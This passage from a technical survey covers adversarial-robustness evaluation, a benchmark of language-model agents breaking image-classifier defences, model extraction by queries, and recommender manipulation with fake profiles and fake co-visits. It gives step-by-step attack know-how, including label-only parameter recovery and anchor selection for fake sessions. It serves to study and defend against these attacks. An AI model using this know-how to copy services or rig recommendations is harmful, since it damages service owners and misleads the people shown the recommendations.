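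The same mistakes have continued. *Auto-ART* describes work by Kassis and colleagues (2025) on diffusion purifiers, whose robustness collapsed when the attacker computed the gradient correctly. Earlier tests had also run the purifier only once per image. If an attacked image gets the wrong label on 20% of runs, an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one error. The purifiers still failed when the label was chosen by majority vote over several runs. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can also mask gradients with some choices of batch size and learning rate.

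### AutoAttack

The usual advice after these failures was to test every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. The 2019 guidelines *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommend using several different attacks and checking that they have converged, meaning that more steps would no longer help. This takes expert work for each defence, and the result depends on how hard the evaluator, who is often the defence's inventor, tries to break it.

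In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench leaderboard. It has no settings for the evaluator to tune. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four main attacks:

1. **Auto-PGD with the usual loss** is PGD that adjusts its own step size and accepts any wrong label.
2. **Targeted Auto-PGD** aims at particular wrong labels and uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
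3. **Targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary** looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary with a chosen wrong class. It succeeds if that change fits the budget.
4. **Square** changes square blocks of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the model's scores but no gradient.

The second loss deals with a common way of hiding gradients by accident. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the correct one a score 5 higher than the other, so that its probability is 99.3%. Multiplying both scores by 20 changes no label, but it raises the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient of −log p_y practically disappears. For a true class y and a target t, Auto-PGD instead maximizes

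−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − ½(z_(3) + z_(4))),

where z_(k) is the k-th largest score. Multiplying all the scores by 20 leaves this ratio unchanged.

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than in the original tests in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points, according to *Auto-ART*. The standard set helped because developers could no longer choose a weak attack, and because one of its attacks, Square, can find errors even when the gradient is useless.

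AutoAttack runs the same attacks against every defence. Against the rounding filter described above, three of its four components would have no gradient to follow, so the result would depend on Square alone. An adaptive attacker would replace the filter's gradient so that all four components work. AutoAttack is therefore a good test for an ordinary network with adversarial training, but only a minimum requirement for a defence that adds new processing.

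Some attacks are stronger than AutoAttack even without a new defence. *Auto-ART* cites Margin Decomposition, a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. *Auto-ART* also cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most damaging attack.

### Faulty attack code

Even a well-designed attack can fail because of the software that runs it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Each attack had the same limit on how often it could run the model or compute a gradient. AttackBench plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget for every attack, then forms a combined curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget.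 An attack's "optimality" measures how close its own curve is to the combined curve, and 100% means that the two coincide.

Auto-PGD's optimality score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in one public library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. An engineer who used the weaker version could report that a model is robust without making an obvious mistake. Some other implementations crashed under certain conditions. Optimality only compares attacks with each other, so a score of 100% does not rule out a stronger attack outside the comparison.

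An easy precaution is to run the attack first on a classifier without a defence. PGD made ResNet-50 mislabel every image at 4/255 in the earlier test, so an implementation that leaves a similar undefended model with substantial accuracy at that perturbation size probably has a bug.

### Can language-model agents do the adaptive work?

Adaptive testing would take much less work if software could design the attacks. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well language-model agents do this. They searched 612,495 papers for defences of image classifiers and narrowed them down to 211 with public code and sufficiently different methods. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours. The benchmark uses 51 implementations from 46 papers, along with 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course.

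The agent receives the code, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the unaltered ones. The agent follows the steps a human expert would take. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations each model got through.

| Step completed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
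|---|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 15 | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the whole defence | 12 | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 8 | 13 |
| Break the defence with a many-step attack | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defences, and in 29 of those cases it never obtained a usable gradient. Those 29 failures are not evidence either way about whether the defences are robust. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

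Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, shown in the last two rows below.

| Agent | Simplified exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate, because the first version gives the number of defences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke as six in one place and nine in another, but the gap between the columns is far larger than this uncertainty. The exercises are real defences rewritten to be easy to analyse, which means that much of the difficulty of the research implementations lies in understanding and running messy code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research implementations.

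Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. They also warn that breaking the benchmark's implementation of a defence does not prove that the published defence is broken, since they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings.

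These scores are an outdated measure of what agents can do. The benchmark's public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents devised attacks that succeeded 100% of the time against a hardened language model, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated methods, but it did not test image defences.

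### Estimating robustness without an attack

Several recent proposals try to judge a model's robustness from its internal behaviour. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, argue that robust accuracy depends too much on the chosen attack, norm and budget, none of which an operator can know in advance. Their alternative, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), assumes that a robust model responds mainly to the outlines of objects, while a fragile one responds to scattered pixels. It works as follows:

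1. Choose about ten unlabelled images, which need not relate to the model's task.
2. Take the model's own answer for each image as the label, and compute the gradient of the loss once.
3. Keep only the signs of the gradient, and mark the edges in the resulting map and in the image.
4. Measure how similar the two sets of edges are, and average the result over the images.

SGA ranked 14 classifiers in 18 seconds on one graphics processor, while AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to evaluate a single large model on 1,000 images.

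Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 models by checking, for each pair, whether SGA and PGD ranked the same model higher. The two methods agreed on 83.7% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was about 96% for classifiers compared under the Euclidean norm and 87% under the maximum norm. It was 70–76% for multimodal models that answer questions about images, a group of only five. When they scrambled the positions of the gradient's entries, the overall average fell to 62%, which supports the idea that the outlines matter.

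The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. SGA has 4,608 possible configurations, and choosing the best one for each group would have raised agreement to 97.8%, but that requires already knowing the correct ranking. Among seven vision-language models, SGA usually ranked PGD's top model fifth. Agreement with PGD also cannot show that SGA would catch a case where PGD is wrong. Because SGA relies on the gradient, a defence that hides gradients might distort its score too. A ranking also doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

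Another metric, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, measures how well a network separates the classes in its internal representation. It is about 30 times faster than PGD, but its designers validated it only on convolutional networks, according to *Auto-ART*. In its own test, *Auto-ART* found a rank correlation of at least 0.81 between the index and AutoAttack. A correlation of 0.81 means the two rank about 90% of pairs in the same order, if there are no ties.

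Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives a reason to distrust measures based on how smoothly an attack proceeds. He trained two small networks to resist PGD on pictures of clothing, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. During attacks at 0.1, their average losses rose in nearly the same way, yet at 0.2 their robust accuracies were 8% and 68%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because he recorded the loss curves at 0.1, where the networks had similar robust accuracies of 73% and 75%. His result for gradient direction is stronger evidence. The network that was much more robust at 0.2 had less stable gradients at the start of the attack, so stable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness.

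Wang and colleagues recommend SGA for screening many models before a full attack-based test. Even for screening, a developer should not discard candidates because of small differences in score. Ten models form 45 pairs, and at 84% agreement SGA would put about seven of those pairs in the wrong order.

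## How can a model be copied by querying it?

A rival who copies a model by querying it wants a product to sell. Other attackers want a surrogate they can use to prepare an attack, which may require a different kind of copy.

### What the copy has to match

A rival mainly needs a copy that is accurate on the task, while an attacker preparing adversarial images needs one that agrees with the target even where the target is wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call this agreement "fidelity".

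High accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the target. Suppose each classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. They agree on all 1,000 if they make the same 100 mistakes, but on only 800 if they misclassify entirely different images.

The strictest goal is to recover the parameters. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) defines functionally equivalent extraction as building a model with the same raw output as the target for every possible input. The parameters need not be identical, because an attacker can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, or reorder the neurons in a layer, without changing any output. An attacker who sees only labels can recover even less, because multiplying all the final scores by the same positive number leaves every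 label unchanged.

### Three queries that give away a small model

A logistic regression with two features computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))).

Inverting the formula turns each answer into a linear equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

There are three unknowns, so the attacker needs three queries.

| Input | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
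| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1.00 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2.00 | w₂ = −2 |

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers achieved functionally equivalent extraction of logistic regression in 2016. This means the copy gives the same output as the target on every input, up to rounding. Extracting a logistic regression with d features takes d + 1 queries, or 150,529 if the input is a 224 × 224 colour image.

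If the service returns only a label, the attacker can use binary search to find points where the label changes. In this example, these points all lie on the line x₁ = 2x₂, so the attacker learns that w₂ is −2 times w₁. The size of the weights remains unknown, since weights of 10 and −20 would produce the same labels.

### Training a copy on the target's answers

A neural network has no such simple inverse, but an attacker who only wants accuracy or fidelity doesn't need one. The attacker collects images, sends them to the target and trains a new network on the answers. If the service returns probabilities, the training minimizes

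−Σ_i Σ_c p_c(x_i) log q_c(x_i),

where p_c(x_i) is the probability that the target gives to class c for image x_i, and q_c(x_i) is the copy's probability. If the service returns only a label, p_c is 1 for that label and 0 for the others.

An attacker learns more from each query when the model returns probabilities instead of only a label. If it returns 51% cat, 46% fox and 3% dog, for example, the attacker can tell that the image is close to the boundary between cat and fox.

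In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) copied a model using only the labels it returned. They trained a first copy on a small set of handwritten digits labelled by a commercial service, MetaMind. They then created new queries by moving each image a small step in the direction that changed the copy's score for that image's label fastest. This concentrated the queries where they would reveal most about the target's decision boundaries. After 6,400 queries, the service misclassified 84% of the adversarial images made using the copy.

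Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz showed in *Knockoff Nets* (2019) that the queries do not have to resemble the target's training data. They sent the target ordinary photographs from other collections and trained the copy on the returned probabilities. They copied a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

An attacker without suitable photographs needs far more queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Maini and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to generate images on which the copy and the target disagreed. The copy reached 99% of the target's accuracy on photographs of house numbers after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. At an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 queries, 20 million would cost $20,000, compared with $6.40 for the 6,400 queries in the MetaMind experiment.

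Most of these experiments copied small classifiers, and their costs do not carry over directly to today's large multimodal models. Zhao and colleagues report that researchers have also reconstructed object detectors and path planners for self-driving cars by querying them.

### Copying a recommender from its ranked lists

A sequential recommender predicts what a user will want next from the items they have recently viewed or bought. It usually returns a ranked list without scores, but this list can still carry much more information than a class label. Specifying an ordered list of ten items from a catalogue of 10,000 takes about 133 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for one of ten classes. Real lists carry less because some items appear far more often than others.

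Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, built copies without any genuine user histories:

1. Start an invented history with a random item and ask the target for recommendations.
2. Choose an item from the returned list and add it to the history.
3. Ask again, and repeat until the history is long enough.
4. Train the copy to rank items in the same order as the target after each step of each history.

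An attacker who builds each history by choosing items from the target's own recommendations gets histories that the target scores as plausible. Building a history over 50 queries also gives the attacker 50 training examples, one for each list of recommendations returned.

The copy cannot learn from scores it never sees, so the training compares pairs of items. Let s_i be the copy's score for the item in position i of the target's list, and s_n(i) its score for a randomly chosen item outside the list. The loss is

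Σ_i max(0, s_{i+1} − s_i + λ₁) + Σ_i max(0, s_n(i) − s_i + λ₂).

The first sum penalizes the copy for getting the order of neighbouring items wrong, and the second for scoring an unlisted item too close to a listed one. Suppose the target ranks a kettle above a toaster, but the copy scores the kettle 2.0 and the toaster 2.3. With λ₁ = 0.5, this pair adds 0.8 to the loss. The penalty disappears once the kettle's score is at least 0.5 above the toaster's.

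A live platform makes this harder. The attacker has to create each history through an account or an anonymous session, and the displayed list may include advertisements or have been filtered or reordered by other components. The invented clicks may also enter the training data, so heavy querying could alter the model the attacker is copying.

With a copy of the model, an attacker can compute gradients and run unlimited trials that never appear in the target's logs. The attacker can use the copy to prepare adversarial images, or to choose fake profiles that should promote an item on the real recommender. The copy only needs to match the target's outputs on the images or items involved in the attack, so it can be useful even if it isn't good enough to sell.

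### Finding where a neuron switches on

Recovering the parameters of a neural network requires information about individual neurons. Research has focused on networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, in which each hidden neuron outputs max(0, w · x + b). The neuron is active when w · x + b is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The network's scores change linearly with the input until a neuron switches between these two states, at which point the slope changes abruptly.

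An attacker who receives the raw scores can find these points by moving along a line through the input space. Take a network with one neuron, f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), which switches at the point X = (1, 1). Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, describe the measurement that an attacker makes there. It compares the output on both sides of X with the output at X:

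D(Δ) = [f(X + εΔ) + f(X − εΔ) − 2f(X)] / ε.

With ε = 0.1, the attacker gets D = 6 in the direction (1, 0) and D = 3 in the direction (0, 1), so the first weight has twice the magnitude of the second. In the direction (1, 1), D is 3. D would be 9 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite. The attacker now knows that the weights are proportional to (2, −1) or (−2, 1). In a larger network, the other neurons add only linear terms near X, and these cancel in the subtraction.

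Researchers call a neuron's weights, up to an unknown factor, its signature. The attacker must then find out on which side of the switching point the neuron is active. Once they have done this for every neuron in the first layer, they can calculate that layer's output for any input and repeat the method on the second layer.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended this approach to networks of any depth in 2020, but in general they had to guess the sign for each neuron, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method, whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each added neuron. They demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million parameters. Both attacks needed the raw scores to very high precision.

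### Recovering parameters from labels alone

A service that returns only "cat" or "dog" hides the changes in slope. Chen, Dong and colleagues published the first attack that overcomes this in theory, for networks that choose between two labels. The number of steps it needs grows roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten. They recovered networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but a network with a large input can have many parameters and few neurons.

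Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, put the largest network recovered by that attack at four neurons. They proposed using the shape of the decision boundary instead. The boundary is flat wherever no neuron switches, and usually bends where one does. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Find two inputs with different labels, and use binary search to reach the boundary between them.
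2. Move along the boundary in a straight line until the line leaves it, which shows that the boundary has bent.
3. Record this "dual point", and measure the direction of the boundary on each side of it.
4. Collect many dual points and group those that belong to the same neuron.
5. Calculate each neuron's signature from its group, and then determine its sign.
6. Repeat for the next layer.

Step 3 accounts for a large share of the queries because the attacker runs one binary search per input value to measure the boundary's direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with 40 queries per search, measuring both sides of one dual point takes about 246,000 queries.

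Carlini and colleagues reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. They concluded that an attacker who sees only the predicted labels can extract such networks with a polynomial number of queries and in polynomial time. They noted that the attack would miss a neuron that doesn't affect the shape of the decision boundary, but considered such neurons unlikely in a normally trained network.

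### The dispute over the cost

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, objected that some neurons almost never switch between active and inactive. The attack needs at least two dual points for each neuron. If a neuron is active for a share p of random inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is one half when p is 0.5, but about two in a million when the neuron is inactive for one input in a million.

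Researchers trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In each layer, they identified the neuron least likely to be active and the one least likely to be inactive. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth. In a separate test with a million dual points, the number found for a neuron was closely proportional to its switching probability. The attacker would therefore need exponentially more queries as the network gets deeper.

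Leaving an always-inactive neuron out of the copy does no harm, because its output is zero, but an always-active neuron influences everything after it. Ito and colleagues left one always-active neuron out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more dual points reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off.

Their measurements are evidence that label-only attacks take exponential time, but do not prove that every such attack must. They searched with random inputs, whereas an attacker might find a way to steer towards the rare switching points. Their 20-layer networks were also much deeper than the one Carlini and colleagues attacked, so the objection does not contradict that experiment.

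Ito and colleagues also proposed a way around the problem. While a neuron is active, ReLU passes its value through unchanged, so its weights combine with those of the next layer. If the neuron is almost always active, an attacker can estimate the combined effect from dual points in that next layer. The copy then behaves like the target except in the rare cases when the neuron is inactive. An attacker who accepts this tiny difference may avoid the exponential search, so the dispute depends partly on the attacker's goal.

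In August 2026, Chen, Tang and colleagues criticized the running time instead. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, they pointed out that the 2024 paper had left out the time needed to group the dual points, because a simple implementation would take weeks. Extrapolating from a small sample in which each comparison took more than two seconds, they estimated that grouping 100,000 points for the first layer of the same 935,370-parameter architecture would take 825,843 hours, or about 94 years. The gap between "weeks" and 94 years suggests that the estimates assume very different hardware or code.

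Chen, Tang and colleagues replaced the slow comparison by estimating a neuron's signature from each dual point. Two points from the same neuron give nearly parallel vectors, which are quick to compare. The first layer took 6.36 hours, although they used the network's gradients to find the dual points. "Polynomial" describes only how the running time grows, so Carlini and colleagues could be right about the theory even if their method took decades on a network of this size.

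*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) addressed a separate weakness in the 2024 attack, the step that determines the signs. Carlini and colleagues had tested this step on trained networks with access to the networks' internals. An updated version of their work demonstrates it without such access, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

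Ito and colleagues' method recovers the signs from dual points the attacker has already collected. The boundary's direction tends to vary more relative to a neuron's signature on the side where the neuron is active and contributes to the boundary, so the method compares the variation on the two sides. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it got 506 of 510 signs right using 50 dual points per neuron, while the older method got 337 right with the same points. Both methods started with error-free values for the earlier layers.

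They then extracted complete trained networks using only labels. The copies agreed with the targets on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but this does not show how often they agree on real pictures. The result also does not settle the objection about depth, because the networks had at most six hidden layers and no always-active neurons were found.

### The networks actually recovered

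| Label-only attack | Network | What was recovered | Access beyond labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | At most four neurons in two hidden layers | All parameters | None |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 832 neurons in four hidden layers | All 935,370 parameters, as reported | Internal values in the trained-network tests |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Same architecture as the row above | Signatures of the first layer and of 238 of 256 neurons in the second | Gradients, to find dual points |
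| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Four hidden layers of 64 neurons | Signatures of two layers and of 26 neurons in the third | None |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | The two convolutional layers | None |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons | All neurons except those that are never or almost never active | None |

The trained networks in this table that were recovered completely from labels alone had at most 96 hidden neurons. Recovering the roughly 2,600 parameters in LeNet-5's two convolutional layers took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries. At the assumed price of $1 per 1,000 queries, that would cost $2.1 million, vastly more than training a new LeNet-5.

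The attacks also assume that the target accepts any real numbers as input and calculates with high precision. A photo service that accepts 8-bit images cannot receive the tiny changes these measurements require, and resizing or compression would distort the input further. All the targets in the table were the researchers' own networks.

Earlier attacks commonly assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, but two papers from 2026 recover it along with the parameters. Shen and colleagues guess the number of neurons in a layer and then examine the recovered weights of the next layer. If the first layer has 16 neurons and the guess is 20, those weight vectors end in four zeros. Their attack uses raw scores. Liu and colleagues do something similar for convolutional networks, where the positions of the zeros reveal the size and spacing of the filters. Their method also works with labels alone.

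### Making a copy more expensive

A service can make its outputs coarser by rounding its probabilities, returning only the top few, or returning only a label. Rounding does little to protect a small model. If the logistic regression above returned two decimal places, the attacker would calculate weights of 0.99 and −1.99. With one decimal place, they would be 0.85 and −2.20. Returning only labels rules out the simple equations, and earlier work on parameter recovery treated it as a defence. Label-only attacks have since weakened that defence, and it never prevented an attacker from training a copy on the labels.

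Restricting a model's output deprives honest customers of information they may need. A photo site, for example, needs scores to identify uncertain cases for human review, and a recommender has to show its list to be useful. Adding random noise to the probabilities also makes them less useful to honest customers, and if the noise never changes the top label, it does nothing against an attacker who uses only labels.

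**Rate limits** work best against attacks that need the most queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, 6,400 queries take a week, 20 million take 55 years and 2.1 billion take more than 5,700 years. An attacker with 200 accounts could send the 20 million in 100 days. The same limit would also stop a shop that needs labels for 50,000 product photographs a day, so a service usually has to make exceptions for its largest customers, and a rival can pose as one of them.

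Monitors designed to catch evasion queries might also catch an extraction attack that searches for dual points, because the search sends long runs of nearly identical inputs. They are much less likely to catch an attacker who trains a copy on thousands of different photographs, because those inputs don't closely resemble one another.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) analyses a customer's queries as a group. It measures how far each new query is from earlier ones and raises an alarm when the distances stop following the bell-shaped distribution typical of ordinary use. This detected the extraction attacks known at the time, which relied on artificially altered images. An attacker can make the distances look more normal by sending genuine photographs or adding harmless queries, though this takes some extra effort.

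Even a good detector can flag more honest customers than thieves. Suppose ten of 10,000 customers are copying the model, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag nine thieves and about 100 honest customers. Automatically blocking everyone flagged would do more harm than asking staff to investigate, but the copying can continue during an investigation.

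### Proving that another model is a copy

An owner can watermark a model by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret trigger images. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it those images and checks whether it gives the same answers. With 20 triggers and ten classes, if an unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching each unusual answer, it would match ten or more about seven times in a million.

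A watermark can identify a copied model only if the copy reproduces the original's unusual answers to the trigger images. A thief who trains on answers to ordinary images may never send anything that resembles a trigger, in which case the copy doesn't learn those answers. A functionally equivalent copy includes the watermark because it gives the same answers as the original on every input.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, trained a model to use the same internal features for the watermark's trigger images and for ordinary images, so a copy that learns the task tends to learn the watermark as well. This let them claim ownership of a copy with 95% confidence after querying it fewer than 100 times. The watermark lowered the original model's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average. Further training or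 pruning may still weaken a watermark, though it may also make the copy less accurate.

Some ownership tests leave the original model unchanged, so they don't affect honest users. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses the distance between examples and a model's decision boundaries, which is usually greater for training examples than for others. A copy trained on the model's answers inherits part of this pattern. The owner measures these distances in the suspected copy for private training images and for new images, and a clear difference suggests copying. In the paper's experiments, 50 training images were enough for more than 99% confidence.

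Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that dataset inference could wrongly accuse an independent model trained on different images from the same distribution. A thief could also escape detection by using adversarial training on the copy, though this made it somewhat less accurate. An owner therefore needs to try such a test on independently trained models before relying on it, and it is safer to treat a positive result as one piece of evidence than as proof.

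Watermarks and ownership tests require access to the suspected copy. They can therefore help against a rival who sells the copy to the public, but not against an attacker who keeps it private and uses it only to prepare adversarial images or fake profiles.

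## How can outsiders manipulate what a recommender shows?

A recommender learns from what people do, so a seller who wants a product recommended to more people can fake some of that behaviour. The seller can post ratings from fake accounts, use scripts to visit pages, and use language models to write fake customer reviews. The seller can also alter the product's picture or description if the recommender uses them.

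### Fake profiles

Many early recommenders predicted a user's rating of an item from the ratings of similar users, called neighbours. Suppose three neighbours gave a film 2, 3 and 2 stars. If all neighbours count equally, the predicted rating is 2.3. Five fake neighbours who give the film 5 stars raise the prediction to 4.0. If 300 genuine neighbours had given the film an average of 3 stars, the same five fakes would raise the prediction only to 3.03. Items with few ratings are therefore easier to promote this way.

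A fake user becomes a neighbour of genuine users by rating other items similarly. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) added 25 to 100 fake users to a large set of film ratings. Each fake user rated every film, because the recommenders under attack gave little weight to users who had rated few of the same films.

Attackers have several simple ways to choose the other ratings. The table shows how three kinds of fake profile might rate the same films.

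| Profile | Blockbuster with an average of 4.2 | Little-known film with an average of 1.8 | Film to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Popular-item | 5 | No rating | 5 |

A random profile draws its ratings of other films from a single site-wide distribution, for which Lam and Riedl used a mean of 3.6 stars and a standard deviation of 1.1. An average profile rates each film close to that film's own mean, so it agrees with more genuine users, but the attacker has to know the means. A popular-item, or bandwagon, profile gives high ratings to a few well-known items. The attacker only needs to know what is popular, and anyone who liked those items may become the profile's neighbour.

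*Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such simple profiles often fail because they ignore the finer patterns that connect users and items. They can still work on small datasets. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Amazon ratings of musical instruments, adding fake users equal to 3% of the 1,429 genuine ones. Against a matrix-factorization recommender, random profiles put the target item in the top-ten recommendations for 26.5% of users, and popular-item profiles for 29.7%. Against LightGCN, a recommender based on a graph neural network, the figures were 6.0% and 7.2%.

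### Promoting and demoting an item

Lam and Riedl distinguish "pushing" an item, so that the system recommends it to more users, from "nuking" it, so that fewer users see it. They also mention attackers who want to make the recommendations worse overall and drive customers to a competitor.

If a recommender uses star ratings, attackers can demote an item by having fake users give it one star. Demotion is harder when the recommender learns only from clicks and purchases, because accounts can't express dislike. The attacker then has to promote other items until they push the target off the list. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that research concentrates on promotion partly because attackers can also use it to demote items in this way. Some platforms do record negative signals. The X feed described earlier predicts blocks as well as likes, so a group of accounts could try to demote an author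 by blocking them.

An attack can change an item's predicted rating a lot without changing the recommendations users see. If the last film on a user's top-ten list has a predicted rating of 4.5, raising a target film's predicted rating from 2 to 4 still leaves it off the list. Lam and Riedl therefore argued for judging attacks by their effect on those recommendations, which the hit ratio measures.

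### Fake visits to two items

A shop's list of "people who viewed this also viewed" depends on which pairs of items attract the same visitors. One common measure is the cosine similarity,

s_ij = w_ij / √(w_i · w_j),

where w_i and w_j are the numbers of visitors to items i and j, and w_ij is the number who visited both. Suppose a popular item has 10,000 visitors, the target has 100, and they share 10. Their similarity is 10 / √(10,000 × 100) = 0.01. The attacker then runs 200 fake sessions that visit both items. The popular item now has 10,200 visitors, the target has 300, and they share 210, so the similarity is 210 / √(10,200 × 300), or about 0.12.

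If the same 200 visits had gone only to the target, the similarity would have fallen to about 0.006, because the formula discounts items with many visitors. A seller who only inflates a product's view count can therefore make this kind of recommendation less likely.

*Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) studies attackers who use scripts to open the target and another item, the "anchor", in the same browser session. The attacker may not need accounts, since sites also record visits by people who have not logged in. The paper cites publications in which Amazon described using cosine similarity and YouTube described a version without the square root. Under YouTube's version, the 200 sessions in the example raise the similarity about sevenfold instead of twelvefold.

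The attacker needs enough sessions for the target to overtake the last item on the anchor's list. If that list has five items and the fifth has a similarity of 0.10, about 150 sessions are enough in the example. YouTube also excluded items with very few views, so a new video needed enough visits to pass that threshold.

An attacker with a limited number of sessions has to decide which anchors to use. Let p_j be the share of the site's visits that go to anchor j, m_j the number of sessions it takes to get onto its list, and a_j equal to 1 if the attacker chooses it and 0 otherwise. The attacker solves

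maximize Σ_j a_j p_j subject to Σ_j a_j m_j ≤ m.

An attacker with 500 sessions, for example, should choose three anchors that need 150 sessions and have 6,000 visitors each over one that needs 500 and has 10,000. To demote an item, the attacker promotes the items ranked below it for each anchor. If a competitor's product is fourth in a list of five, the fifth and sixth products both have to overtake it to push it off the list.

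Outsiders usually do not know the similarities, but they can see the lists. An attacker can add visits gradually and stop when the target appears. If the site hides the number of visitors, the attacker can estimate it from public information such as the number of reviews, and correct the estimate whenever the target appears earlier or later than expected. Yang, Gong and Cai tested this on an artificial site with 100,000 items. An attacker who saw only the lists gained almost a third as much exposure as one who knew all the visit counts. Even the better-informed attacker gained exposure on only a fraction of 1% of visits.

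They also tested the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, and report that all five were vulnerable. On YouTube, they used one computer to promote 20 videos within three weeks. On average, each promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 anchor videos, which together had more than 600,000 views. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because YouTube's other ranking rules and its defences against fake views were running at the time. But the 600,000 views were of the anchor videos, so they don't show how many people saw or clicked on the promoted video. The tests are also nearly a decade old, so they don't show whether the attack would work today.

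### Choosing the fake profiles by optimization

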